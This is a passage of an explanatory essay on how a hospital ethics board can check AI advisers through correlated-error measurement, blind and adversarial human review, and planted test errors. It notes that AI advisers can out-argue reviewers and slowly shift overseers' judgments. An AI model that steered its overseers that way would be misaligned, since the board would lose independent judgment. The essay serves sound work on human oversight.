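| Retelling from another point of view | 24% |
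| Open request for advice, with no list of verdicts | 55% |

A model thus contradicted itself after a change of narrator almost as often as it contradicted another developer's model. The last row is the least certain, because another model had to infer a verdict from free-form advice. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed in 54% of the altered versions, compared with 9% for verdicts that only the other person was at fault. Disagreement between advisers may therefore be a better sign that a case is ambiguous than that one adviser is mistaken.

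Sending every adviser the same file removes accidental differences in wording, but the file's point of view could still bias them all in the same direction. The hospital can check for this by submitting two versions of the case, one told from the doctor's side and one from the family's. For example, three advisers might rate how acceptable it would be to break the promise, with any rating above 50 counting as approval.

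| Adviser | Doctor's account | Family's account |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 58 |
| B | 76 | 46 |
| C | 45 | 41 |

If the hospital used only the doctor's account, it would see two advisers firmly agree and one disagree. Using both accounts shows that who tells the story strongly affects A's and B's answers, and changes B's verdict. C opposes breaking the promise in either case, so the board should read C's reasons with particular care.

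Repeating a question also shows how stable an answer is, but a stable answer can still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions 50 times each. Where it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

### Biases that models learned from people

Models from different developers may share a mistake because they all learned it from people. Spiro sorted forecasting questions by subject and compared the models' average bias on each subject with that of Metaculus forecasters. For questions that closed before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns correlated at 0.87. On technology, the models and the forecasters both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points. Since the forecasters on those earlier questions could not have used ChatGPT, Spiro infers that the models picked up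 existing human biases from their training data.

This result is tentative because the correlation rests on five subjects and narrowly misses statistical significance. It falls to about 0.55 without technology, which had only 16 questions from that period. Spiro also tested whether the models had influenced Metaculus forecasts. After ChatGPT appeared, Metaculus forecasts shifted towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the true outcomes. Once he accounted for that, he found no clear influence, though the test would have missed a small effect more than half the time.

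Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, found similar evidence on questions without an agreed answer. They asked 26 models from six developers and 500 people for numerical judgments on matters that the law leaves to a standard of reasonableness, such as how long a police traffic stop should take. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but they varied less than people's and tended to favour governments and companies. The models' answers were also closer to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. Patel and colleagues consider these findings suggestive and in need of more systematic research. The demographic resemblance may arise because people in these groups wrote a large share of the text that every developer trains on.

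Neither a second developer nor an unexposed panel would reveal a bias of this kind. Several models trained on the medical writing of 1961 would probably all have advised doctors to hide a cancer diagnosis, and a panel of doctors who had never used a computer would have agreed. A sealed record from that year would have contained the same advice. To find the bias, the doctors would have had to ask people their books and colleagues left out, above all patients.

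### Choosing advisers by measured correlation

Different brand names are weak evidence of independence, so an institution should measure it directly. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating each model's accuracy and its shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples before relying on agreement between models. A hospital could build such a set from reports with planted factual errors and from past cases on which nearly everyone agrees. It should count how often all the candidate models fail together and how often each pair does. If three advisers fail together on 3% of cases, a set of 100 will contain only about three such failures, so a few hundred cases would be better.

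For contested cases, the hospital can compare models' ratings with human ratings instead of a right answer. Kim and colleagues did this with 20 models that rated how well job applicants fit a position. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and found that, for a typical pair of models, the differences had a correlation of about 0.65. This correlation measures how much models depart from human ratings in the same way, whether or not the human ratings are right. The human rating should be an average over many people, because a single person's unusual rating would make every model look wrong in the same direction.

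An adviser needs to be accurate as well as weakly correlated with the others, because one that answers at random has a correlation of zero with everyone. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The smaller models were right 66% of the time on the general set, compared with 89% for the leading ones. At those rates, a second leading model from another developer would contradict about 52% of the first one's mistakes and 6% of its correct answers. A small open-weight model would contradict about 57% of the mistakes but 33% of the correct answers. With the small model, the hospital would get a few more useful warnings but about five times as many false alarms.

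Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared failures without any answer key. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compared the texts with a file-compression program. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) that of two texts joined together, the distance between them is

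(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Two texts that compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes separately and 1,600 bytes together have a distance of 0.5. If they compress to 2,000 bytes together, they have fewer patterns in common and the distance is 0.83. The researchers also scrambled the texts and corrected for the distances that remained, to exclude similarity that came only from using the same characters.

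They then tested the same models on ten sets of questions with known answers. On all ten, pairs of models whose texts were further apart shared fewer mistakes, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Shared failure in excess of chance was about half as high in the most different pairs as in the most similar. Similarity of meaning between two models' answers hardly predicted shared failure, so reading two reports side by side may be a bad way to judge whether the models that wrote them are independent.

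However, the average rank correlation was only −0.22, and Tieman and Markou have not tested whether advisers chosen this way perform better as a group. The method could help a hospital narrow down a long list of candidates before comparing the remaining ones on its own cases.

### What varied advisers cost and how long they stay different

The fees are small. Spiro spent about $20 to $30 on roughly 1,700 forecasts, or less than two cents each. A long case file costs more, but the total would still be very small for a board with 24 cases a year. If each report takes 15 minutes to read, two additional reports per case would add 108 hours of reading a year across the board's nine members.

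Disagreements add to this. If three advisers agreed with each other as often as the models in the Reddit study did, at least one would dissent in 29% to 44% of cases, or about 7 to 11 of the board's 24. That seems manageable for an ethics board, but not for a service that handles thousands of requests a day. Such a service would have to set a higher threshold and would miss more as a result.

Varied advisers also make it easier to shop for a preferred answer. Suppose each of three advisers wrongly approves of breaking a promise in 10% of cases. If they err independently, at least one approves in 27% of cases, and a doctor who needs the bed can quote that one. The more independent the advisers' errors are, the more likely the doctor is to find such an answer. Rewording the question gives the doctor more chances to get one. The hospital can prevent most of this by fixing the advisers and the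 wording in advance, logging every query, and giving the board either all of the answers or none.

When the three advisers agree, members may wrongly count their views as three independent opinions. A note on the report could state that, on past cases, the three have been equivalent to about 1.4 independent opinions.

Advisers may not stay as different as they are now. Results from Kim and colleagues and from Hossain and colleagues suggest that models make more similar mistakes as they become more accurate. The cause is unclear. Hossain and colleagues tested one possible cause, a common method of training models on preferences, and found that the correlation among three small models fell slightly after the training, from 0.17 to 0.15. Developers also train on overlapping collections of web text, which contain more AI writing every year, and some use other companies' models to generate training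 data. Both practices could make models more alike, though none of these studies measured how much.

A higher correlation does less harm if the models also make fewer mistakes. On the general set used by Hossain and colleagues, two of the small open-weight models would both be wrong on about 16% of questions, compared with about 5% for two of the three leading models, despite the leading models' higher correlation. On the safety set, which is closer to moral judgment, the figures are about 19% and 21%, so using the leading models would not reduce shared errors there. An answer counts as wrong here if it differs from the dataset's label, and the labels on safety questions may sometimes be mistaken.

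Any measurement of correlation goes out of date when a developer replaces a model, often within months. The hospital should repeat its tests with each new version and keep the old results, which would show whether its advisers are converging. It could also store a copy of an open-weight model and keep consulting it. The copy's medical knowledge will become more outdated every year, but later models can't influence it.

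## Human reviewers assigned to argue against the advice

When several advisers agree, nobody has a particular reason to look for something they all missed. In adversarial review, the hospital assigns people to find the strongest case against a recommendation, and a supporter has to answer them before the board votes.

The procedure could have five steps:

1. A coordinator outside the board picks two reviewers. Neither the board's chairman nor the doctor who wants the bed has a say in the choice.
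2. The reviewers read the human-written case file and record their own verdicts before they see the adviser's report.
3. They read the report and each write a page without using AI. The page gives the strongest objection, names the people the recommendation would harm, and identifies the premise most likely to be false.
4. A board member who favours the recommendation answers in writing, also without AI.
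5. The reviewers mark each objection as answered or unanswered. An unanswered objection puts the recommendation on hold until two people who took no part in the dispute have judged the case. If there is no time for that, the board hears the objection read aloud, votes, and re-examines the decision within a month.

In the case of the elderly patient, a reviewer might object that the family agreed to a risky operation only because a doctor had promised intensive care afterwards. The premise most likely to be false might be that no other hospital can take the younger patient, and a few phone calls could settle that.

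The procedure can use three kinds of critic. A devil's advocate argues against a recommendation because they were assigned to. A real dissenter believes the recommendation is wrong. A blind reviewer judges the case without knowing what the adviser recommended, and may end up agreeing with it. A devil's advocate objects to sound and faulty recommendations alike, so the board learns nothing from the existence of an objection and has to judge its content. A blind reviewer's disagreement, however, is itself some evidence against the recommendation.

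### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on devil's advocacy found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) reports a similar result for middle managers working on strategic decisions. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) used a planning task with 25 groups to compare devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose an alternative. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer.

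The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that assigning someone to disagree could replace real disagreement, and describes two experiments on the question in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All of them favoured a low sum, but the researchers had scripted the messages each participant received so that in some groups one member appeared to argue for a high sum. The arguments were identical, but participants learned either that they were the member's own opinion or that the experimenter had asked for them. Afterwards, people who had faced a real dissenter listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in support of their own position.

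The second experiment tested whether a devil's advocate works better if everyone knows that she believes what she is arguing. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then listed as many solutions as they could. Only people who had faced a real dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones. Knowing that the advocate was sincere made no difference. Nemeth suggests that people don't engage with someone playing a part because they have no chance of changing that person's mind.

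These results are compatible with Schwenk's. Schwenk compared having a devil's advocate with having none, while Nemeth mainly compared a devil's advocate with a real dissenter, so an assigned critic may be better than no critic but worse than a real dissenter. Nemeth also measured people's thoughts and ideas rather than whether they reached the right decision. This is partly an advantage for moral questions, because researchers can tell whether people have considered both sides without knowing the right answer.

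*Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006) used a task with a right answer. Groups of three students chose one of four pilots for an airline. One candidate was clearly the best based on all the information, but in most groups the researchers divided the information so that each student's share made the other three candidates look better.

| Opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
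|---|---|
| All three favoured the same inferior candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody favoured the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Dissent helped even when it was mistaken. Groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 54% in groups that agreed from the start, and talked more about the best candidate. The researchers had to form the groups partly by what people already thought, so the students who favoured the best candidate may also have been better judges. Members of an ethics board all read the same file, so they have fewer unshared facts to bring out. The experiment suggests that dissent helps groups find neglected information, but doesn't show that it corrects a mistaken view of promises.

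Like the 28 groups that agreed from the start, a board that has gradually adopted its adviser's outlook most needs a dissenter and is least likely to have one. A devil's advocate may not be an adequate substitute. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) report that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing project when they had both a devil's advocate and real disagreement.

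The hospital should therefore use the verdicts from the second step to find reviewers who really disagree. A reviewer whose verdict went against the recommendation can present that verdict as her own view, with a date showing that she reached it before reading the report or writing any objections. No one has tested whether this would avoid the loss of effect that Nemeth found.

### What one ally changes

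A dissenter can also help colleagues who have doubts but keep quiet. In the experiments Solomon Asch described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Scientific American, 1955), participants went along with a unanimous wrong answer about 37% of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, participants gave the wrong one only about a quarter as often. Nemeth says in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, and that one challenger frees others to speak even if the challenger is wrong.

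The pressure to conform that Asch studied also affects opinions. *The power of social influence*, a recent replication, found that participants judging lines made errors 33% of the time, or 25% when they earned money for correct answers. On political statements, which had no correct answer, people conformed 38% of the time. It is therefore plausible that an ally would help with moral questions too, though Asch's own result about allies comes from judgments of lines.

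But an ally mainly helps people who privately disagree with the group. In the experiment by Venerina and colleagues, people who followed an AI that gave reasons nearly always wrote down the same answer in private. A board member whom the adviser has convinced has no private doubt for an ally to help her voice, so she needs an objection she hasn't already considered.

### The Mayfield case and blind review

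The FBI's misidentification of Brandon Mayfield is the standard example of the risk of letting reviewers know the first conclusion, though the causes of the error are disputed. An examiner named Green made the match. A second examiner, Massey, verified it and a unit chief, Wieners, reviewed it, both knowing what Green had concluded. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the FBI withdrew the match.

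An international panel of fingerprint experts called the two later examinations "tainted". The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, however, found too little evidence in its *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* that the verification procedure had caused the error. The prints were unusually similar because a computer had searched an enormous database for the closest candidates. Massey was a retired examiner who did not depend on Green for promotion. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert from outside the FBI, also matched the print to Mayfield.

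Moses's error makes office politics a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that someone who had never heard of the match would have made the same mistake. Moses evidently knew the FBI's conclusion too, because he later recalled that his mind had "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review. He also said that since becoming unit chief in 2001 he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications.

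Dror describes how such reviews make evidence look stronger than it is. If a DNA examiner knows that an eyewitness has identified the suspect, the court counts that identification twice, once through the eyewitness's testimony and again through its effect on the examiner's conclusion. Similarly, a reviewer who reads the adviser's report first would repeat part of it to the hospital.

A simple model shows what this costs. Suppose a reviewer who knows the recommendation goes along with it automatically with probability h. Otherwise she judges for herself, and approves sound recommendations with probability a and faulty ones with probability b. Then

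approval of sound recommendations = h + (1 − h)a

approval of faulty recommendations = h + (1 − h)b

Suppose a reviewer who hasn't seen the advice catches 70% of faulty recommendations and objects to 10% of sound ones. Her approval then triples the odds that a recommendation is right. If she reads the advice first and defers to it half the time, whether or not it is right, she catches only 35% of faulty recommendations, and her approval multiplies the odds by about 1.5. Her objections remain as credible, because she is still seven times as likely to object to a faulty recommendation as to a sound one, but she makes half as many. The hospital appoints reviewers to find errors, so they should judge the case before they read the advice.

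*A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), the inspector general's follow-up report, describes how the FBI now hides the first examiner's conclusion from the verifier in its riskiest cases. A supervisor picks the blind verifier from a different team and supplies an unmarked photograph. Verifiers also receive prints that the first examiner excluded or found inconclusive, so they can't assume that every print is a match. The examiners told the inspectors that they couldn't guess the first conclusion. The hospital would need a similar mixture. If reviewers only receive cases in which the adviser recommends breaking a promise, they will know its recommendation as soon as they receive a file.

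The FBI also reopened 174 older identifications that resembled Mayfield's. Blind verifiers confirmed all of them, which is consistent with a detectable error rate between zero and about 1.7%. But a fingerprint has one true source, whereas a blind reviewer who disagrees with a moral recommendation may be the one who is mistaken. Hiding the current recommendation also doesn't undo what the reviewer has learned from earlier reports.

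Disagreement is useful only if somebody looks into it. In April 2004 the Spanish police reported that they disagreed with the match, and the FBI Laboratory declared itself "absolutely confident" without first finding out why they disagreed. The inspector general concluded that the Laboratory should have learned their reasons and then brought in an examiner who had not yet committed to a conclusion. Under the new rules, two FBI examiners who disagree first exchange notes and talk. The inspector general had worried that one might simply persuade the other, so the hospital's fifth step sends disputes to new people.

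### Planted errors and catch rates

Adversarial review can become a ritual. From 1587, the Catholic Church had a devil's advocate argue against each candidate for sainthood, until it abolished the traditional post in 1983. It later invited Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her, then decided his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that Hitchens improved the scrutiny anyway, but the outcome doesn't show whether the process would have stopped an unsuitable candidate.

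The hospital can test its reviewers by mixing deliberately faulty recommendations with the real ones. The coordinator keeps a sealed list of the faulty ones and withdraws each before it can affect a patient. Some should contain a factual error. Others should leave out something important, such as a promise made to the family, or rest on a value judgment that nearly everyone rejects, such as giving a patient lower priority because he has no relatives to complain. The hospital should report the results for each type separately, since reviewers who are good at checking numbers may still overlook a bad moral premise.

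Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, a catch rate p of 70%. Its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.10

A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors either way, from 50% to 90%. A formula better suited to small samples gives 48% to 85%. The hospital can't tell whether its reviewers catch most errors or only about half. With 80 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 80%.

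Twenty fake cases would almost double the work of a hospital board that sees 24 real ones a year. An FBI team proposed putting difficult non-matches into up to 10% of blind verification packages. At that rate, the board would need about eight years to reach 20. Realistic fakes are also hard to make. Wieners and several examiners tried to make decoy prints but found the work slow, and the laboratory settled for mixing in real cases with different outcomes. To share the work, a hospital association could write one set of fake cases and use it in training sessions at many hospitals.

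A reviewer who objects to everything catches every error, so the catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Suppose 5% of the adviser's recommendations are faulty, and reviewers raise objections that nobody can answer against 70% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. In a year with 24 cases, they would catch 0.84 faulty recommendations on average, miss 0.36, and hold up 2.3 sound ones. Only about 27% of the holds would be justified. That may be acceptable if a hold delays a decision by a day and a missed error kills someone, but not if most cases are urgent.

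A more basic limit of planted errors is that they only measure how well reviewers find mistakes that the person planting them can recognize. If the adviser has taught everyone in the hospital to undervalue promises, nobody will think of planting a recommendation that undervalues them. The coordinator could instead plant recommendations that the board rejected almost unanimously before it had an adviser, or that an unexposed panel rejects now. If today's reviewers let these through, the adviser has probably changed their judgment, although the hospital still has to find out whether the change was a mistake.

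### Shared premises, stronger arguments and ignored objections

Reviewers may also share the premises they are supposed to question. Someone who has worked with the adviser for two years will look for flaws in its reasoning but may never question how it weighs years of life. Reviewers from outside the hospital, including people who avoid AI, are more likely to question this. Patients' relatives are too, and they are often the ones a broken promise harms.

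The adviser may also out-argue the reviewers. It can reply to any objection within seconds and at any length, and the experiment by Tamura and colleagues suggests that such replies can change people's minds. This is why a board member writes the answer, which the hospital could limit to one page. A reviewer doesn't have to win the exchange, because the board decides whether the answer is good enough. If she changes her mind, her objection should stay in the file with a note on what convinced her.

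Even a correct objection is useless if it has no effect. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. They argue that an overseer must understand enough to see when to intervene and have enough control to act. An unanswered objection should therefore put a recommendation on hold automatically. The hospital should also publish how many objections its reviewers raised each year and how many changed a decision. If none ever does, either the adviser is very good or the board is ignoring objections. Planted errors can help to show which.

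### Objections written by AI

An AI can write objections faster and more cheaply than people can. Criticism may help a board reject faulty recommendations, or it may just make the board reject more recommendations, both sound and faulty.

The house-price experiment by Le and colleagues comes close to separating these effects. Seeing evidence on both sides made people more accurate overall, even though it led them to reject some of the AI's correct answers. The experiment by Tamura and colleagues can't show whether AI-written objections improve moral judgments, because there were no right answers to compare the judgments with.

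The hospital could test whether AI-written objections improve the board's judgment by planting errors in some recommendations. Suppose the board approves 90% of sound recommendations and 60% of faulty ones without the objections. If the objections reduce these figures to 60% and 40%, the board catches more errors but is no better at telling good advice from bad. Its approval still multiplies the odds that a recommendation is right by 1.5, while its rejection now divides them by 1.5 instead of 4. If the figures instead change to 85% and 25%, the objections have improved the board's judgment.

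AI-written objections also bring back the influence that the review is meant to check, because the AI critic determines which objections the board considers. If the critic gives as little weight to promises as the adviser does, it might object only to the transfer's cost and the risk of a lawsuit, and the board would still believe it had heard the other side. Using another developer's model only partly helps, because leading models make many of the same mistakes. AI-written objections should therefore come after the human ones, in a separate and clearly labelled list, and should not count as the review.

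A reviewer who secretly asks a chatbot for objections causes the same problem without the label. Two reviewers might hand in the same three points, and the board would mistake this for independent agreement. As with a panel, supervised sessions would largely prevent secret chatbot use.

### What review costs and how long reviewers stay useful

If two reviewers each spend 90 minutes on each of 24 cases a year, they use 72 hours of skilled time. The board's discussions will also take longer. In the experiment with the pilots, groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and groups that agreed for about 15. If the board's nine members each spend 11 extra minutes per case, they use about 40 more hours a year.

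Criticism can also strain a group. Schweiger and colleagues found that managers who used devil's advocacy accepted their group's decisions less readily, even though the decisions were better. On an ethics board, some of this reluctance may be healthy, but members who feel under constant attack may stop recommending anything controversial. The FBI's unit chiefs told inspectors that they do not treat a disagreement between examiners as an error by either of them, and the hospital could adopt the same rule. The managers who used devil's advocacy also needed less time as they gained experience.

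The adviser's reports will slowly influence the reviewers who read them, just as they influence board members. In the earlier, invented illustration, the gap between a person's first rating and the adviser's shrank by 2% per case. At that rate, the gap would shrink by about 38% in a year for a reviewer who handled all 24 cases. If eight reviewers shared the work, each would handle six cases, and the gap would shrink by about 11%. A large pool of occasional reviewers is therefore better than two specialists, provided each reviewer gets enough practice to stay good at the task.

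The hospital can't wait for a falling catch rate before replacing reviewers, because it would need about 90 planted errors before the fall and another 90 after it to detect a drop from 70% to 50% reliably. Fixed terms of a year or two are more practical. Showing reviewers the planted errors they missed may help those who have become careless. It will do less for a reviewer who read the faulty recommendation closely and agreed with it, and the hospital should replace that reviewer with someone who has not worked with the adviser.
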